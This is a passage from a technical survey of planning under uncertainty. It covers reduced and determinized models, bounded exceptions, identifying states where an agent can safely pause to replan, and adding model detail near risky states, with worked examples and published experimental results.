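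If $\rho = 0.2$ and the agent always reaches the goal when it stays within the plan, it has at least an 80% chance of reaching the goal without replanning. This holds even if every state outside the plan is a dead end, but in that case replanning can't raise the chance.

If there are no dead ends, the agent can replan whenever it leaves the plan. As long as each new plan meets the same threshold, the probability of replanning at least $n$ times is at most $\rho^n$. The agent has at most a 4% chance of replanning twice or more, and on average it replans at most

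$$\rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 0.25$$

times per trip. A lower threshold means fewer interruptions but more planning at the start.

These limits depend on the model's probabilities being correct. The threshold also gives every way of leaving the plan the same weight, so a 20% chance of having to replan counts the same in a quiet courtyard as on a railway crossing.

Pineda and Zilberstein tested RFF with a threshold of 0.2 and a determinization that kept only the most likely outcomes. RFF failed almost every time on a travel problem from the 2008 competition, because the goal couldn't be reached through those outcomes alone. Schmalz writes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that faster replanners in general still lack a guarantee of success.

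### Planning for a limited number of surprises

RFF limits the probability of leaving the plan, while *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) limits the number of unexpected outcomes the plan covers. Pineda and Zilberstein divide each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which the plan always allows for, and exceptions, which it allows for at most $k$ times.

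To do this, they add a counter $j$ to each state, recording how many more exceptions the plan will cover. It starts at $k$. If outcome $i$ of an action has probability $p_i$ and leads to state $s_i$, then while $j > 0$ the model is

$$(s,j) \longrightarrow \begin{cases} (s_i,\,j) & \text{with probability } p_i \text{ if } i \text{ is primary} \\ (s_i,\,j-1) & \text{with probability } p_i \text{ if } i \text{ is an exception} \end{cases}$$

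When $j$ reaches 0, the model leaves out exceptions and scales up the probabilities of the primary outcomes to sum to 1. The original FF-Replan is the special case with one primary outcome per action and $k = 0$.

For the sidewalk robot, staying on the sidewalk could be the primary outcome and sliding the exception. With $k = 0$, the plan has no action for the street. With $k = 1$, it includes what to do after one slide but assumes the robot won't slide again.

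Suppose each step has a 0.7 probability of producing the outcome in the model, independently of the others. Over five steps, the probability of at least one surprise is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

and the probability of more than one is

$$1 - 0.7^5 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 \approx 47\%$$

Planning for one exception reduces the chance that events go beyond what the original plan covers from 83% to 47%, and planning for two reduces it to 16%. But each extra exception adds states for the planner to consider, so planning takes longer.

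### Computing the next plan during an action

Covering even one exception also lets an agent act while it replans. When the sidewalk robot slides for the first time, its plan still has an action ready, such as driving back to the kerb. The robot can start that action and compute its next plan while it is moving. Pineda and Zilberstein call this continual planning.

The robot doesn't yet know where its current action will take it. It might reach the sidewalk or slide again, so the planner adds an imaginary starting state that leads to every possible result of the action, with the correct probabilities. The new plan covers all these results, including the exceptions, and allows for up to $k$ further exceptions. When the action ends, the robot looks up the state it has reached in the new plan and continues from there.

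If planning finishes before the action does, the robot never has to stop. In the five-step example, there would still be a 47% chance of a second surprise, but it wouldn't interrupt the robot, which would already have a new plan. But if planning takes longer than the action, the robot may have to wait wherever the action has left it.

Pineda and Zilberstein addressed this in 2019 with an anytime version, which plans during every action. The agent doesn't have to stop, though it may act on a poor plan if it has had little time to compute. They also suggest planning for likely exceptions before they occur.

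### Measurements on a racetrack

Both papers test these ideas on a simulated racetrack with about 35,000 states. Each state consists of the car's position and velocity. The goal is to reach the finish line in as few moves as possible. The car can change its speed slightly at each move, but sometimes it slips and keeps the same speed, or accelerates in a slightly different direction than intended.

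In the 2014 experiment, each move took one second. With $k = 0$, the car had no action ready when a surprise occurred, so Pineda and Zilberstein had it make a quick plan to stop and then compute its next full plan. The total cost included the time and moves this took. For the planner with one primary outcome per action, the total cost was at least 30% above a theoretical lower limit with $k = 0$, but within 4% of it with $k = 1$.

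The planner with $k = 1$ did better, although its average planning time was between 19 and 106 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 milliseconds for $k = 0$. Both times are short compared with a one-second move. The extra computing gave the car better plans and let it keep driving while it replanned.

The 2019 experiment measured plan quality without counting planning time or any loss from stopping. The table compares each reduced model, with one primary outcome per action, to a planner that uses the full model. It gives the range across three finish-line positions.

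| Exceptions covered ($k$) | Extra cost of reaching the goal | Planning time relative to the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19–35% | About 0.01% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–2% |
| 2 | 1–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | Less than 1% | 48–119% |

Most of the benefit comes from covering the first exception. With $k = 3$, planning for one of the finish lines took longer than solving the full problem, because the counter creates several copies of each state. When planning time before each move was fixed at 200 milliseconds or less, $k = 1$ with a single primary outcome was clearly the best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to do about as well.

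These figures come from a single track, and the best value of $k$ may differ elsewhere. In Blocksworld with exploding blocks, the 2019 planner succeeded in 214 of 500 trials with $k = 1$ and in 252 with $k = 3$. FF-Replan succeeded in 187 or 200, depending on the version.

### Which outcomes to keep

Planners with the same value of $k$ can do very well or very badly depending on which outcomes count as primary. Pineda and Zilberstein show this with a car crossing a triangular network of roads, where only some locations have a spare tire. The tires most likely stay intact on each move. A planner that kept only this outcome reached the goal in 30 of 50 trials on the easiest problem and in none on the seven hardest. When the planner instead assumed a flat tire on every move, it succeeded in all 50 trials on nine of the ten problems and ran out of time on the last.

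Expecting the worst works here because it keeps the car on roads with spare tires. It does badly on the racetrack, where a planner can't make a sensible plan if it expects every attempt to accelerate to fail. Treating every outcome as available also does badly there, because the car can occasionally gain speed by accident, and the planner may count on these accidents instead of trying to accelerate. This more than doubled the cost of reaching the goal.

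Pineda and Zilberstein found no simple rule for choosing the outcomes, so they had a program try every determinization on a small problem and use the best one on larger problems of the same type. For the triangular road network, the best determinization was the one that assumes flat tires. This method works only if the small problem has the same dangers as the large ones.

### Where forced replanning can happen

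Once a planner has produced a plan, anyone with the full model can work out where the agent might be forced to replan. Let $D$ be the set of states that the agent might reach while following its plan $\pi$ and for which the plan has an action. Forced replanning can begin in the states

$$F = \{\,s' \notin D : T(s,\pi(s),s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in D\,\}$$

These are the states just outside the plan that the agent could enter by chance. If the sidewalk robot's plan covers no exceptions, $F$ includes the street. If its developers add sliding to the model, the plan will have an action for the street, so the street is no longer in $F$. But if they still leave out the chance of a wheel getting stuck on the kerb, being stuck there becomes a new state in which the robot may have to replan.

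The choice of model, made before the agent takes its first step, therefore affects where the agent can be forced to replan. The methods described here choose models to improve plans and save time, and they treat every state as an acceptable place to replan. In the 2014 racetrack experiment, a millisecond of planning that held up the car counted the same anywhere on the track. That is reasonable on an empty track, where a stopped car loses only time. On a street, the planner needs a different approach, such as adding detail to the model near risky states or replanning only in safe ones. Otherwise, a planner that minimizes total travel and planning time will choose a route where every surprise would stop the robot in traffic over a slightly longer one where it would stop in a courtyard.

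## Recognizing states where it is safe to wait

To replan only where it is safe to wait, an agent has to distinguish those states from the ones where waiting is dangerous. Several planners do this by labelling some states "safe". But researchers use the word in two ways, and only one of them means that the agent can stop there and think.

### Two definitions of a safe state

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as safe if the agent can probably still reach a goal from it. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) makes this exact by defining a state as safe if at least one path leads from it to a goal. By this definition, every state that isn't a dead end is safe.

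In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) call a state safe if no sequence of outside events alone can turn it into a dead end. They credit the idea to Cserna and colleagues, but their own definition is stricter, and safe waiting requires that stricter condition.

In one of the 2018 test problems, a robot crosses a grid full of moving obstacles. A robot that can still move out of an obstacle's way is in a safe state by the first definition but not the second, like the car on the train tracks. The grid also contains bunkers, which obstacles bounce off, so a robot in a bunker can think indefinitely.

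To prove that their planner keeps the agent safe, Cserna and colleagues separately assume that every safe state has an "identity action", which leads back to exactly the same state. This is the old assumption that the world stays the same while the agent does nothing, $T(s,\text{NOP},s)=1$, restricted to safe states.

Only the second definition justifies waiting, and even then the agent may gain little. Chrpa and colleagues count a state as a dead end only if the agent couldn't reach its goal even with the most helpful events possible. A robot in a safe state therefore still has some chance of success, but that chance may be tiny. The definition also covers only the agent's own goal, so a state can count as safe even if the robot is blocking a fire engine.

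The definition also ignores how likely an event is, so a lane with one car a year counts as unsafe, just as a motorway does. A meteorite could destroy a robot in a courtyard, so no state would be safe if developers listed every possible event. They have to leave some events out for the label to be useful.

### Safe for a limited time

Many states are safe for a while. Chrpa (2022), in *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments*, calls a state $n$-dangerous if events could turn it into a dead end in $n$ steps. A dead end is 0-dangerous, and a state is safe if events can never turn it into a dead end.

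One of Chrpa's examples comes from a video game in which platforms shrink from large to medium to small and then vanish, killing anyone standing on them. A large platform is 3-dangerous because it is three changes away from vanishing. If solid ground is one move away, the agent can think for two steps and leave on the third. In general, an agent in an $n$-dangerous state can think for $n$ steps minus the number it needs to get away, provided nothing can block its way out.

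A journal article with the same main title, *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments*, presents a method for computing a lower bound on $n$. Underestimating $n$ does not endanger the agent. If the true value is 5 and the bound is 3, the agent just leaves earlier than it needs to.

If the model includes probabilities, the agent can also compute how risky a wait would be. Let $p_n(s)$ be the probability that $n$ steps of NOP, starting in $s$, leave the agent in a dead end. Then $p_0(s)$ is 1 for a dead end and 0 for any other state, and

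$$p_{n+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\text{NOP},s')\,p_n(s')$$

A state is safe to wait in if $p_n(s)=0$ for every $n$. If a collision is a dead end, $p_{10}$ for the robot in the street is the 40% risk calculated earlier.

*Real-Time Motion Planning for Agile Autonomous Vehicles* (Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron, 2002) describes a planner for vehicles such as small helicopters. The planner builds a tree of possible routes whose main branching points are places where the vehicle could hover or stop. Before adding such a point, it checks that the vehicle could stay there for $\tau$ seconds without a collision, a property called $\tau$-safety. A truck moving at 15 metres per second would reach a point 60 metres ahead of it in four seconds, so the planner would reject that point if $\tau$ were five.

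The vehicle then always has at least $\tau$ seconds to compute a new plan. Frazzoli and colleagues recommend making $\tau$ long enough that the planner will very probably succeed in that time. $\tau$ can be infinite if all the obstacles are fixed. If some move, the check requires advance knowledge of their motion, or at least a cautious estimate of it, which Frazzoli and colleagues admit is a very limiting assumption.

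Some vehicles can't stand still. *Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) gives the example of a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't delay its next action until it has a complete plan. Frazzoli and colleagues suggest that such a vehicle could enter a steady turn instead of hovering. The full circle of airspace it waits in then has to stay clear.

### How SafeRTS proves that a state is safe

Cserna and colleagues' 2018 planner, SafeRTS, controls an agent that must choose its next actions within a fixed time, often too short to find a complete route to the goal. The user supplies a rule, or predicate, that marks some states as safe. In the grid of moving obstacles, it marks the bunkers. In the other test problem, a racetrack where only the car moves, it marks every state in which the car is standing still.

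The planner has to work out which other states lead to a marked one. A path from a state to a marked state is a safety proof. Cserna and colleagues measure effort in expansions, where expanding a state means listing all the states that one action can lead to. SafeRTS divides its effort as follows:

1. It spends ten expansions searching for the goal.
2. It picks the most promising state that it has found but not yet expanded, and spends up to ten expansions looking for a path from there to a marked state.
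3. If it finds a path, it records every state on it as safe. If it doesn't, it doubles the limit for the next round, so that a harder proof has a better chance.
4. When time runs out, it also labels as safe every state it has explored that leads to a safe one. It then moves the agent to a safe state on the way to the most promising part of the search. If it has found none, the agent stays where it is, if it can.

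A rough estimate of the distance to safety guides the second step. In the grid, the estimate is the number of cells to the nearest bunker. On the racetrack, it is the number of steps the car needs to stop. The car can change its speed in each direction by one per step, so a car moving four cells east and two cells north per step needs four steps to stop.

SafeRTS can pass safety back in this way because the agent chooses its own actions. A junction with five exits is safe if one of them leads to safety, because the agent can take that exit. It is a dead end only if all five exits lead to dead ends. A predicate that recognizes a few safe states is therefore more useful than a detector that recognizes a few dead ends. Proving that one state is safe shows that every state on the path to it is safe too, but finding a dead end usually doesn't show whether the state before it is safe.

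The agent doesn't choose what happens while it waits, so a state is safe to wait in only if every possible outcome of NOP is acceptable. A cell next to a bunker has a one-step safety proof, but an obstacle may still pass through the cell. In 2018 Cserna and colleagues called the bunker "safe" and the cell next to it "comfortable". In 2019 they called both safe, which loses a distinction an agent needs when looking for a place to stop.

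### Results in traffic and on the racetrack

Cserna and colleagues compared SafeRTS with LSS-LRTA*, a standard planner that searches only for the goal. The traffic problem used 100 random 50-by-50 grids. Each cell had a 50% chance of being an obstacle's starting position and a 10% chance of being a bunker. The racetrack problem used three maps, with 25 starting positions each.

LSS-LRTA* hit obstacles in both problems, even when it had time for 1,000 expansions per action. A variant that searched for the goal in the same way, but noted any marked states it came across, did better but was still not reliable. SafeRTS never failed, and in traffic it reached the goal almost as quickly as an agent following an optimal route computed in advance.

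A safety proof was easier here because the planner could see every obstacle and knew exactly how each would move, and the agent's actions always had the intended effect. Cserna and colleagues also prove that no planner with limited time can be safe in every problem. In their example, a road forks, with the goal at the end of one branch and a dead end on the other. If the two branches look identical as far as the planner can search, it has to guess which one to take.

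### How hard it is to find a proof

The 2019 paper introduces a problem called Airspace, in which the difficulty of a proof depends on where the agent is. An aircraft has to cover a long distance, and at each step it moves forward by as many cells as its altitude, so flying higher is faster. However, each cell above altitude 1 has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle. The predicate marks altitudes 0 and 1 as safe, so a proof is a clear path down to one of those altitudes.

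The second column follows from the 5% density. The next three are averages over 100,000 states at each altitude. The last combines them to estimate how many expansions the planner would need, including failed attempts, to find a safe state by trying random ones.

| Altitude | Chance of a collision per step at constant altitude | Share of states that are safe | Expansions in a successful proof | Expansions in a failed proof | Expansions per safe state found |
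| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.70 | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| 19 | 62% | 0.06 | 68 | 7 | 178 |

Safety proofs are longer and harder at higher altitudes. A planner with time for 50 expansions could easily find safe states at altitude 10 but would usually find none at altitude 19. Failed proofs are short because an aircraft that is about to crash has few possible futures to examine. In a version with fewer obstacles, the aircraft flew faster on average when the planner spent only 10% of its time looking for the goal and the rest on safety proofs.

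By the path definition, 70% of states at altitude 10 are safe. But an aircraft that started at a random position there and held its altitude for five steps while it planned would have a 92% chance of hitting something.

Cserna and colleagues also prove that finishing exploration before attempting any proofs is at least as efficient as alternating between the two, because further exploration may bring the search closer to a marked state. SafeRTS alternates, so it sometimes repeats work.

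### Detecting dead ends and traps

A planner can look for dead ends to avoid instead of looking for safe states. One way is to learn from failed safety proofs. If SafeRTS has expanded every state reachable from a given state and found none marked safe, none of them leads to safety. The 2019 version records these states and doesn't search them again. In Airspace, this avoided only 0.5% to 2.5% of extra expansions, and the agent didn't reach its goal significantly faster. Cserna and colleagues expect a larger benefit where the agent keeps returning to the same area.

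A detector can also recognize a group of dead ends at once by looking for a trap, a condition that rules out the goal and that no action can end. For example, if a delivery robot falls into a steep-walled canal and none of its actions can get it out, then "in the canal" is a trap, wherever in the canal the robot is and whatever it is carrying. The detector needs to check only whether any action ends the condition, so it doesn't have to search from each state.

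*On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena* (Chrpa, Pilát and Med, 2021) mentions a tool called "trapper" that runs reasonably fast but finds only some dead ends. A missed dead end is dangerous if the agent assumes that every unflagged state is safe.

Chrpa, Pilát and Med compute which states are safe from a list of events, so nobody has to mark them by hand. Their method uses the fact that many events can be undone. A ship that enters a harbour can leave, and in their version of the platform game a platform that vanishes comes back at full size. If further events can undo every event that might happen while the agent waits, the world can always return to the state in which the agent started waiting. If the agent could reach its goal from that state, it can still reach it after any of those events, at least with some luck, so the state is safe.

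For each event, the program draws a diagram of the values a variable can take and the events that change one value into another. A ship can return to its starting position, but an underwater vehicle that changes from "working" to "destroyed" can't change back. If the program can't show that an event is reversible, it treats the event as possibly fatal. It then checks whether such an event could occur while the agent does nothing.

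This check overestimates the danger by design. It combines everything that events could make true at any time, even things that could never be true at once. Suppose a canal lock floods if both gates are open, but each gate can open only while the other is closed. The check would still count a flood as possible. The agent might then refuse to wait in a safe place, but it wouldn't overlook a flood that was on the list.

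### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists have a related concept for vehicles that can't stop or turn instantly. A vehicle is in an inevitable collision state if it will crash whatever it does, even if it hasn't touched anything yet. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) gives a definition in terms of paths:

$$\mathcal{X}_{ICS} = \{\,x : \text{for all } \eta \in \Gamma(x,\infty) \text{ there is an } s \ge 0 \text{ with } \eta(s) \in \mathcal{X}^-\,\}$$

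Here $\Gamma(x,\infty)$ is the set of all endless paths that the vehicle can physically follow from $x$, $\eta(s)$ is the point at distance $s$ along a path, and $\mathcal{X}^-$ is the set of forbidden states, such as those inside a mountain.

A planner can prove that a state isn't an inevitable collision state by finding one path that stays clear forever, such as braking to a halt in front of a fixed obstacle. To prove that it is one, the planner has to rule out every path, which Bekris notes is computationally hard for most realistic problems. He adds that with moving obstacles, the planner also has to know where they will go. A car usually can't know exactly how others will move, so in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff's car follows an intended path only after verifying that it is safe, and otherwise switches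 to a fail-safe one.

A vehicle can be outside the inevitable collision states and still not have time to deliberate. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If a barrier blocks the whole road 50 metres ahead, the car can still avoid it, but only by braking within half a second. If it keeps its speed for one second while it thinks, it will be 30 metres from the barrier and a crash will be inevitable.

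### Events that the model leaves out

All these methods use a model to check what could happen, so they can't show that a state is safe from an event the model omits.

Suppose that $E$ is the set of events that can really happen, and that a reduced model contains only some of them, $E'$. Let $S(E)$ be the states that no sequence of events from $E$ can turn into a dead end. Every sequence of events in the reduced model is also possible in the real world, so if both models agree on which states are dead ends,

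$$S(E) \subseteq S(E')$$

Removing events from the model can add states to the safe set but never take any away. If the model contains no events, every state that isn't a dead end is safe to wait in. If the sidewalk robot's model had no cars, its planner would treat the street as being as safe to wait in as the courtyard.

Some omissions make the agent more cautious. If only somebody else can open a gate, and the model leaves this out, a robot behind the gate appears to be in a dead end, although it only needs to wait. The two models then disagree about which states are dead ends. But the added caution doesn't make up for leaving out the cars.

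In tests described by Chrpa, three small underwater vehicles searched for mines in Leixões harbour in Porto, using plans from an automated planner. The planning system could deal to some extent with failed tasks, delays and poor communication, but it didn't consider passing ships or currents. In later simulations, a ship destroys any vehicle it runs into. A safety check based on the model from the harbour tests would have approved a shipping lane as a place to wait.

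The reversibility method would make the same mistake. If the list of events omits collisions, it includes only ships coming and going, which is reversible, so every cell looks safe. A longer search wouldn't help either, because the proof contains no error to find.

### What can make up for a missing event

People can supply knowledge that the model lacks. A rule such as "never treat a roadway as safe" keeps the sidewalk robot from stopping among cars even if its model leaves them out. But the rule applies only to the place where the robot stops. The planner still uses the reduced model to find a way there, so it might "prove" that the robot is safe because it can reach a courtyard by crossing a busy road.

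A rule can also become wrong when the environment changes. "Standing still is safe" is correct on Cserna and colleagues' racetrack but false as soon as a second car joins. A rule also can't refer to something that the agent's description of the state leaves out, such as the queue for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout. Chrpa and colleagues expect the same experts who write the model to identify the safe states. If these experts forgot about ships when they listed the events, they may well forget about them again when they mark the safe states.

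Another option is to make pessimistic assumptions. When Chrpa and colleagues look for a plan that events can't disrupt, they assume an event can happen if the facts it requires might have become true, but they let the agent rely only on facts that no event could have changed. This covers bad timing and unlucky combinations of the events that developers listed, but not events they left out. Developers could add a broader event, such as "something may hit the robot anywhere on a road", to cover cars, trams and runaway trolleys without modelling each one. That still wouldn't cover a flood that reaches the robot while it waits on the pavement in an underpass.

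The most pessimistic approach is to treat every state as unsafe until something shows otherwise. Cserna and colleagues' predicate works this way, returning either "likely safe" or "unknown" for each state. The agent may then have no state it can move to that it recognizes as safe. As they point out, any planner will struggle to make progress if the predicate recognizes very few safe states.

If a fuller model exists, the agent can plan with the reduced model and check the plan against the fuller one. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to a car's movements. The method first computes everywhere a detailed model of the car could end up when it tries to follow a path from a simple model. While driving, the car compares this region with the obstacles around it. For example, a car two metres wide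 that can stray half a metre to either side of its planned path needs a gap of at least three metres. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) likewise lets a fast planner use a simplified model while guaranteeing that the real vehicle can follow the plan safely.

Checking whether a place is safe to wait should be easier than solving the full problem. The agent takes only one action, NOP, so the planner can compute $p_n(s)$ for a few candidate places without comparing policies. It still has to know which states are dead ends in the full model, and these may be hard to determine. Kousik and colleagues' comparison corrects errors about how the car moves but doesn't account for what else might arrive, so if neither model includes trains, a robot parked on a level crossing will pass the check.

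## Adding detail to the model near risky states

A robot can look for a safe place before it chooses to pause, but not when it slides into the street, so its developers need to deal with that problem earlier, when they choose the planning model. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose a compromise between speed and detail, in which the planner uses the full model near risky states and a much simpler one everywhere else.

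### Replanning as a side effect

A negative side effect is an undesirable effect that an agent causes because its model or objective omits something that matters. A typical example is a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein extend the term to replanning in a risky state, because an agent that planned with the complete model would never have to replan there. They classify this side effect as irreversible but avoidable, and say that its severity depends on the state.

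Let $\theta'(s,a)$ be the set of outcomes that a reduced model $M'$ keeps for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D(s')$ be true if $s'$ is risky. The side effects of planning with $M'$ are then the states

$$NSE(M') = \{\,s' : T(s,a,s') > 0,\ D(s') \text{ is true},\ s' \notin \theta'(s,a)\,\}$$

for any state $s$ and action $a$. These are the risky states that an action can really lead to but that the model leaves out, such as the street.

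The definition depends only on the model, so the set can include risky states that the agent never comes near when it follows its plan. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use a narrower measure, how often the agent enters a risky state without having an action for it.

### Choosing a model for each action

An outcome selection principle is a rule for which outcomes of an action to keep. One such rule keeps only the most likely outcome, and another keeps them all. The model again scales up the probabilities of the outcomes it keeps, so if it drops sliding, the robot's chance of staying on the sidewalk at high speed rises from 0.9 to 1.

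Most reduced models apply a single rule to the whole problem. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, introduced a more flexible approach. Developers put several rules in a portfolio, and a function $\Phi$, the model selector, picks one for each combination of state and action:

$$T'(s,a,s') = T_{\Phi(s,a)}(s,a,s')$$

For a robot moving through a building, for example, a simple model may work well in open areas, but a narrow corridor requires a more detailed one. The model that combines the two is still a stochastic shortest path problem, so standard planners can solve it.

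The simplest version is the 0/1 reduced model, whose selector keeps either one outcome of an action or all of them. If some policy is certain to reach the goal in the original problem, at least one 0/1 model also guarantees reaching it. This guarantee is weak because a model that keeps every outcome everywhere counts as a 0/1 model, so it doesn't show that a fast one exists.

Finding the best selector can take longer than solving the reduced problem. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows with $|A||S|^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With ten actions and 10,000 states, that is a billion evaluations. Penalizing the agent for replanning in risky states wouldn't avoid this work, because the planner would still have to search the possible models for one with a low penalty. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore use an approximate method.

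### Why the detail belongs before the risky state

The model needs detail in the states that lead to a risky state, as well as in the risky state itself. Suppose developers model everything that can happen in the street but keep only the most likely outcome of each action on the sidewalk. Then no action in the model leads from the sidewalk to the street, and a planner that considers only the states it can reach from the start will never compute an action for the street.

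If the model instead includes every outcome of "go fast" when the robot is on the sidewalk, the street becomes a place the robot might end up, and the planner has to find an action for it. The extra detail is therefore most useful in the states that lead to the risky one.

Including the slide in the model can also change how the robot moves. Suppose a fast step costs 1, a slow step costs 2, and a slide adds $c$ to the cost of the trip. The expected cost is $1 + 0.1c$ at high speed and $2 + 0.02c$ at low speed, so going slowly is better if $c$ is more than 12.5. If $c$ is only 5, the robot will still go fast and slide just as often, but it will have an action ready each time, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's count would be zero. The method keeps the robot out of the street only if the full model assigns a high enough cost to being there.

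### Estimating which states need detail

The selection method has four steps:

1. A person lists features that identify risky states, such as "on a roadway".
2. A program creates small sample problems by taking random walks of limited length through the full problem, and solves them with a standard planner.
3. It uses these samples to estimate the probability of reaching a risky state.
4. It uses the full model in states where this probability meets a threshold, and keeps only the most likely outcome in all others.

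The experiments used a threshold of 0.25 and thirty samples. A lower threshold brings in the full model more often, which makes the agent better prepared but slows the planner down.

RFF's threshold applies to the chance of leaving the plan anywhere, whereas this one applies only to the chance of reaching a risky state.

### Results in three simulated domains

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared their 0/1 model with a determinization that keeps the most likely outcome of each action and with a model that keeps two outcomes. The two-outcome model allows no exceptions and belongs to the family that Pineda and Zilberstein introduced in 2014.

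The first domain is an electric car that buys and sells electricity while parked. Its owner may leave earlier than expected, and a state is risky if the car can no longer reach the charge the owner needs in the time left. The problems are based on four months of charging data from an American university campus. At each step the owner most likely won't announce a departure, so the determinization assumes the owner never does. Between four and six hours after parking, the probability of an announcement is 0.2. If that applies to each half-hour step, there is a 59% chance of at least one announcement in those two hours.

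One of the other domains is a harder version of the racetrack, with walls and potholes. The other is a sailing problem in which a boat crosses a grid while the wind changes at random. The table averages the published results over the four charging problems, six racetrack problems and six sailing problems. Each result is an average over 100 trials. The extra cost is relative to the best possible policy, and the time saved relative to solving the full problem.

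| Domain | Model | Risky states entered without an action | Extra cost | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car charging | Most likely outcome | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
| Car charging | Two outcomes | 8.5 | 35% | 25% |
| Car charging | 0/1 | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racetrack | Most likely outcome | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| Racetrack | Two outcomes | 7.0 | 17% | 80% |
| Racetrack | 0/1 | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
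| Sailing | Most likely outcome | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
| Sailing | Two outcomes | 20.4 | 34% | 67% |
| Sailing | 0/1 | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

The 0/1 model produced the lowest costs in all three domains and kept most of the time savings. It removed the side effects completely in the charging problems and almost completely in four of the six sailing problems.

The 0/1 model's advantage in side effects was small on the racetrack. In Racetrack-Ring-5, the two-outcome model averaged fewer side effects (11.58 against 17.00), and in Racetrack-Square-3 it had none, while the 0/1 model had 0.20. In Ring-5, the 0/1 model still had a lower cost (17% above the best policy, against 30%) and saved more time (94% against 83%), so the better choice there depends on how bad the side effects are.

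Saisubramanian and Zilberstein don't explain the Ring-5 result. One possible reason is that the two-outcome model keeps a second outcome everywhere, even in states below the 0/1 model's threshold. But keeping more outcomes doesn't always help. In one sailing problem, the two-outcome model had 33.15 side effects and the determinization had 9.59, presumably because the two outcomes it kept were often the wrong ones.

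### The threshold on the sidewalk

The threshold can be tested on the sidewalk robot. If each step carries an independent probability $p$ of sliding, the chance of at least one slide in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At high speed, $p$ is 0.1, and the chance is 19% after two steps and 27% after three. At low speed, $p$ is 0.02, and the chance is just under 25% after fourteen steps and 26% after fifteen. So when looking five steps ahead, the program will use the full model if the robot is going fast and leave out sliding if it is going slowly.

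The risk features in all three experiments cover one step ahead. If the whole estimate also stopped there, the sidewalk robot's risk would be 0.1 or 0.02, below the threshold at either speed. The program would then leave sliding out of the model everywhere, and the robot would have to replan in the street, as it did with the original reduced model.

Looking further ahead lets the method account for smaller risks but makes it less selective. A hazard with a probability of 0.001 per step takes 288 steps to reach the threshold. With a lookahead that long, the program would use the full model on almost any stretch of sidewalk where the robot can slide at high speed, losing much of the time saving.

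Sampling adds another error. Suppose the program looks three steps ahead at high speed and estimates the probability of a slide as the share of thirty independent runs in which the robot slides. The true probability is 27%, but the estimate will fall below 25% if the robot slides in seven runs or fewer, which happens about 41% of the time. With 300 runs, the estimate would still fall below 25% about 19% of the time.

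If a hazard has a 1% chance of occurring within the lookahead, there is a 74% chance that it appears in none of thirty runs. More runs would help only if the developers also lowered the 25% threshold, because even a perfect estimate of 1% is far below it. With a 1% threshold, they would need about 300 runs just to have a 95% chance of seeing the hazard at least once.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad the hazard is. Suppose in one place the robot has a 30% chance of rolling into a driveway, where a pause has an expected loss of 1. In another place it has a 1% chance of rolling onto a railway track, where a pause has an expected loss of 1,000. The overall expected losses are 0.3 and 10, but the method adds detail only near the driveway. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein acknowledge that severity varies, but $D(s')$ can only be true or false. A selector that multiplied each probability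 by the size of the loss would put the detail near the track.

Estimating risk from the solutions to the program's sample problems may cause a further difficulty. If the best solution is to go slowly because the robot might slide, the estimated risk of sliding will be low. The program may then leave sliding out of the reduced model, and the planner will go back to choosing high speed.

Pineda and Zilberstein's models, which allow for one exception, don't need such a threshold. They cover the first slide, however unlikely, and they did well on the racetrack. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein didn't include these models in their comparison, so it is unclear whether adding detail near risky states works better than allowing for one exception everywhere.

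### What the counts leave out

Counting side effects doesn't fully measure danger because it ignores how long each pause lasts. At the earlier rate of 5% risk per second in the street, ten pauses of a hundredth of a second carry a total risk of about 0.5%, while a single five-second pause carries a risk of 23%. A determinization usually takes less time to solve than a more detailed model, so an agent that uses one may stop more often but more briefly. The published running times include replanning, but they don't show how much of it happened in risky states.

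A better measure would add up the expected loss from each pause. If pause $i$ begins in state $s_i$ and lasts $n_i$ steps, this is

$$\sum_i p_{n_i}(s_i)\,L(s_i)$$

where $p_n(s)$ is the probability that waiting $n$ steps in $s$ leads to a dead end, as defined earlier, and $L(s)$ is the loss if it does.

The charging problem shows that the count can be a poor measure of the danger of pausing. The car is parked, and each step lasts half an hour, so it has plenty of time to compute. If its owner announces an early departure, the car may be unable to reach the necessary charge, even if it plans instantly. The experiment measures how often the car gets into a bad position without having planned for it. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the car can safely stop and think.

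The results also depend on the risk features being right. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein wrote these by hand for each domain. On the racetrack, for example, the features include whether the next state is a wall and whether the car is moving away from the goal. The method is meant to reflect which states a user considers safe for replanning, but no users took part. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that future agents could learn the features from simulated samples or human demonstrations.

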